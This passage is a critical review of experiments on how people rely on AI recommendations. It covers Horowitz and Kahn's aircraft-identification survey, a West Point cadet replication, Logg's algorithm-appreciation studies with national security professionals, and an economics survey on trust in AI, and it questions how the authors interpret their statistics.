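These make eight combinations. In a ninth condition, participants got no recommendation and could not change their answer. The description of the testing was meant to vary people's confidence in the aid, but it was unrelated to the aid's accuracy, because every kind of aid was right about half the time.

Afterwards, participants answered questions about AI, and the researchers combined the answers into an index of "AI background" from 0 to 1. Two quiz questions measured knowledge, which counted for one fifth of the index. Only 25 people got both questions fully right. Familiarity, such as following news about AI or having studied it, counted for two fifths. Experience counted for the other two fifths and covered programming and whether people had used applications such as translation websites and recognised them as AI.

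The table shows how often people changed their answer after AI advice, as predicted by a statistical model that holds their other characteristics at the average:

| Measure | At the lowest score | At the peak | At the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Whole index | 20% | 25% | 16% |

About half the recommendations contradicted the participant's first answer. If nobody changed an answer that the AI agreed with, a switching rate of 25% means that people changed their answers about half the time when the AI disagreed.

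Horowitz and Kahn see a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. On their account, people with no background in AI are wary of it, people with a little rely on it too much, and people with a lot rely on it about as much as they should.

### How well the curve holds up

The fall at the upper end is less certain than it looks in the table. The model's published coefficients give 16% for the whole index only at a score of 1, and nobody scored above about 0.9. At 0.86, the highest score in the paper's summary statistics, the coefficients give about 19%, almost the same as for people with no background.

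The coefficients also put the peak in switching at a background score of about 0.42, but three quarters of participants scored below about 0.31. For most participants, the model therefore predicts more switching as background increases. The unadjusted averages peak earlier, near the mean score of 0.22. So it is unclear whether the people who switched most knew "a little" about AI or considerably more than average.

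A bigger problem is that the switching rate includes people who corrected a mistake. An appendix comes closer to measuring misplaced reliance by comparing how often people switched from a wrong answer to a right one after AI advice with how often they switched from right to wrong. Among those who had done badly during practice, corrections rose from about 50% of these changes to nearly 70% as AI background increased. That suggests that people who knew more about AI were better at choosing when to switch, although the figure also depends on how often their first answers were wrong. But if a little knowledge produced the most misplaced reliance, this percentage should have fallen before it rose, and Horowitz and Kahn describe it only as rising.

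There is also no obvious standard for calling 20% too little switching and 25% too much. Participants got 53% of the practice aircraft right, barely better than guessing, and the aid was right half the time, so following or ignoring it would have made almost no difference to their accuracy.

Finally, the researchers could not assign people a background in AI. The Dunning-Kruger explanation also depends on how well people think they understand AI, which the index does not measure. The experiment supports the more modest conclusion that people with a moderate background in AI changed their answers somewhat more often than people with none.

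The researchers did randomly assign the description of the aid, which had a small effect. Describing an AI as extensively tested raised switching by 1.7 percentage points. People who already had a fairly positive view of AI responded more to the description than others did.

People who were worse at the task also switched their answers more often after AI advice. Those who had got every practice aircraft wrong switched more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who had got them all right. Horowitz and Kahn treat the practice score as a measure of self-confidence, but it measures ability as well.

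### Cadets at West Point

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

The cadets scored higher than the public on AI background (0.41 against 0.25) and got far more practice answers right (77% against 52%). The model predicts that, after wrong advice from the AI in the easier rounds, cadets would switch to the wrong answer 8% of the time and the public 18%. The cadets' advantage is probably larger than these rates suggest, because people can only give up a right answer if they had one, and cadets probably had more. If first answers in these rounds were as accurate as in practice, cadets gave up about 11% of their right answers when the AI contradicted them, and the public about 35%.

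Kahn and colleagues also report that the two groups rejected right advice about equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of trials. They conclude that whatever protects cadets from overreliance does not reduce underreliance, but the counts don't support this. The cadets' 44.4% is based on 516 trials, about the number expected if it included every easy round with AI advice, whether or not the AI disagreed with them. Cadets could reject a correction only when the AI was right and they were wrong, which should have happened in about 12% of those rounds. The 44.4% therefore seems to consist mostly of trials in which cadets kept a right answer that the AI had confirmed.

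The experiment can't show whether cadets were better at recognising wrong advice or just less willing to change their minds, because there is no usable figure for rejected corrections. Overall, cadets switched their answers only about 60% as often as the public. Switching less often was sensible because they were much better at the task than the aid, which was right half the time, though nobody had told them so.

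Knowledge of AI does not appear to explain the cadets' advantage. Once the researchers allowed for which group people belonged to, AI background did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice. Their model looked only for a straight-line relationship, so it could have missed a curve. But the cadets' average score of 0.41 is almost exactly where Horowitz and Kahn's model puts the most switching, and the cadets switched less than the public. (The two studies weighted the index differently, so the scores are only roughly comparable.)

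Military training may explain the difference, and Kahn and colleagues favour this explanation but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The groups also differed in nationality and sex, and the public answered in 2022, three years before the cadets. The simplest explanation may be that the cadets could recognise the aircraft.

### Professionals who discount everyone's advice

Logg and colleagues tested people who already worked in national security, rather than cadets in training. This was part of their research on algorithm appreciation, the tendency to give advice more weight when it comes from an algorithm.

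In the first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, saw the same estimate of 163 pounds, and guessed again. On average, they moved 45% of the way toward the estimate when told it came from an algorithm and 30% when told it came from other people. In another experiment, 88% of people chose to stake their bonus on an algorithm's estimate rather than another participant's, and 66% chose it over their own.

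People can rely on an algorithm more than on a person and still rely on it too little. Another 671 people received advice either from one randomly chosen person or from an algorithm that drew on the estimates of 314 people. They gave the person's advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's a weight of 0.34. Logg and colleagues argue that the ideal weights were about 0.5 for the person and 1 for the algorithm.

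The comparison with professionals included 301 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk and 70 national security professionals, most of them US government employees or contractors. Everyone guessed the same man's weight and made three forecasts, one about business and two about geopolitics. The lay participants again gave more weight to advice labeled as coming from an algorithm. The professionals gave little weight to advice from either source, less than the 0.30 typical of research on human advice. The groups clearly differed in how much weight they gave advice overall (*p* < 0.001), but the evidence that they responded differently to the label was weaker (*p* = 0.025).

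This looks more like a reluctance to take advice than an aversion to algorithms. It is harder to say whether the reluctance came from expertise. The professionals were older than the lay group, and 67 of the 70 were men. They also averaged only 3.7 on a seven-point scale of how often they made forecasts at work. If expertise was the reason, they should have discounted advice on geopolitics more than advice on a stranger's weight, but the published tests combine all four tasks, so they can't show whether this happened.

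### Did discounting cost them accuracy?

Logg and colleagues report that the professionals' resistance made them less accurate. They scored the forecasts with the Brier score, a measure of error. A forecast of 80% for an event that then happens scores (0.8 − 1)² + (0.2 − 0)² = 0.08. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% always scores 0.5. The table shows how the advice itself did:

| Question | Advice | What happened | Brier score of the advice |
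|---|---|---|---|
| Will Tesla deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016? | 20% | No, it sold 76,230 | 0.08 |
| Will a North American country, the EU or a member state impose sanctions over a cyber attack or cyber espionage by the end of 2016? | 12% | Yes, on 29 December | 1.55 |
| Will the UK invoke Article 50, to leave the EU, before July 2017? | 54% | Yes | 0.42 |

Lay people were more accurate than professionals after receiving advice labelled as algorithmic, but the two groups were about equally accurate after advice labelled as human (*p* = 0.042 for the interaction). Logg and colleagues infer that the professionals lost accuracy because they ignored good advice.

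But the advice had a mean score of 0.68, so a person who adopted it completely would have done worse than one who answered 50% every time. The professionals could still have lost accuracy by discounting it if their own first forecasts were even worse. Three questions are too few to show that discounting such advice generally reduces accuracy, especially when the score on one depended so heavily on timing. If the sanctions had come three days later, the advice on that question would have scored 0.03 instead of 1.55.

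### Two kinds of knowledge

People deciding whether to follow an AI aid have to weigh how often they are right against how often the aid is. Domain expertise makes them right more often. Knowledge of AI should help them estimate more accurately how often the aid is right, which could mean raising or lowering their estimate.

Suppose an aid identifies 70% of aircraft correctly. A novice gets 60% right alone and an experienced analyst 80%. Neither can tell which cases the aid gets wrong, so each should simply go with whichever source they believe is more accurate:

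| | Thinks the aid is right 50% of the time | Knows it is right 70% of the time | Thinks it is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | Keeps own answer | Follows the aid | Follows the aid |
| Analyst | Keeps own answer | Keeps own answer | Follows the aid |

Learning the truth about the aid makes a sceptical novice start following it and an overtrusting analyst stop following it. A sceptical analyst continues to ignore the aid, which was already the right choice. An experiment that averages over these people could find that knowledge of AI raises reliance, lowers it or has no effect, depending on who took part and what they believed beforehand.

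General knowledge of AI may not help people much in judging how far to trust a particular program. Someone can know the three main types of machine learning, one of the quiz questions in the aircraft experiments, without knowing how often a program misreads a wing tip. In Logg's research, people who were more certain they knew what an algorithm is took less advice, whether it came from an algorithm or a person. But skill with numbers could also count as technical knowledge, and in the first weight-guessing experiment, people who had more of it gave the algorithm's advice slightly more weight (*r* = 0.21).

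Knowing a system in detail does not guarantee using it well. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) includes case studies of Army and Navy air defence. Kahn and colleagues warn that automation bias can lead otherwise knowledgeable users to make obvious errors.

### Later evidence from economics

In *Human Trust in AI* (2026), Bernd Irlenbusch, an economist at the University of Cologne, surveys experiments on trust in AI published mainly between 2020 and 2026. The survey gives more support to the pattern among professionals than to the curve.

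Several of the experiments found that people with experience or authority resist useful advice. Ryan Allen and Prithwiraj Choudhury (2022) found more aversion among experienced workers, who felt more accountable for the consequences of accepting bad advice. An intelligence analyst who has to defend her assessment to a superior could reasonably respond the same way. Marie-Pierre Dargnies and colleagues found that managers were reluctant to leave hiring decisions to a more efficient algorithm because they overestimated their own ability. They also found that managers delegated more after feedback on their mistakes. Radosveta Ivanova-Stenzel found that people underused both human and AI agents that outperformed them, which resembles how the professionals in Logg's study treated both sources of advice.

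The result in the survey that most resembles Horowitz and Kahn's curve comes from a study of sales agents by Luo and colleagues (2021). Middle-ranked agents gained most from an AI coach, while the lowest-ranked suffered from information overload and the highest-ranked showed more aversion. But this curve relates agents' job performance to how much they benefited, so it isn't evidence about knowledge of AI. A peak in benefit is also a good outcome, whereas Horowitz and Kahn interpret a peak in switching as a bias.

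Other studies in the survey suggest that lay people's appreciation of algorithms is not always an advantage. Chevrier and colleagues (2024) found that people were more likely to follow poor advice from an algorithm than from a human, and earned less as a result. Logg's lay participants might have done the same if more of the forecasts had been as poor as the one on sanctions.

None of these studies tested military or intelligence staff. Research on the armed forces has mostly measured attitudes. Kahn and colleagues cite work by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow in which military participants trusted AI in principle but held conservative views about how to use and oversee it. Kahn and colleagues call their experiment the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, and recommend repeating it with non-commissioned officers and with mid- and late-career officers.

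### What the public can stand in for

Horowitz and Kahn make a reasonable case for surveying the public. They argue that fairly junior personnel would do this kind of identification, and that there is no reason to assume the public would do it differently. A large survey can also detect effects of one or two percentage points, which would be impossible with the few dozen specialists an experimenter might recruit.

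The cadets' much greater accuracy casts doubt on the assumption. The public's results come from people who could hardly do the task and had little knowledge of their own to weigh against a recommendation. An operator who has studied aircraft for years has much more, and may also know from earlier shifts which types of aircraft the aid confuses.

The survey is more informative about effects that do not depend on skill, such as how describing an aid's testing changes people's willingness to listen to it. Professionals might still respond differently. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described an aid as extensively tested, while the description made almost no difference to the matched members of the public.

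Testing officers one at a time would still not show how established practice affects decisions in a command post. Horowitz and Kahn note that established practice favoured the automated settings in the Patriot accidents. An operator who accepts a machine's answer because her unit's procedures require it may not be biased, and knowing more about aircraft or AI would not necessarily change what she does.
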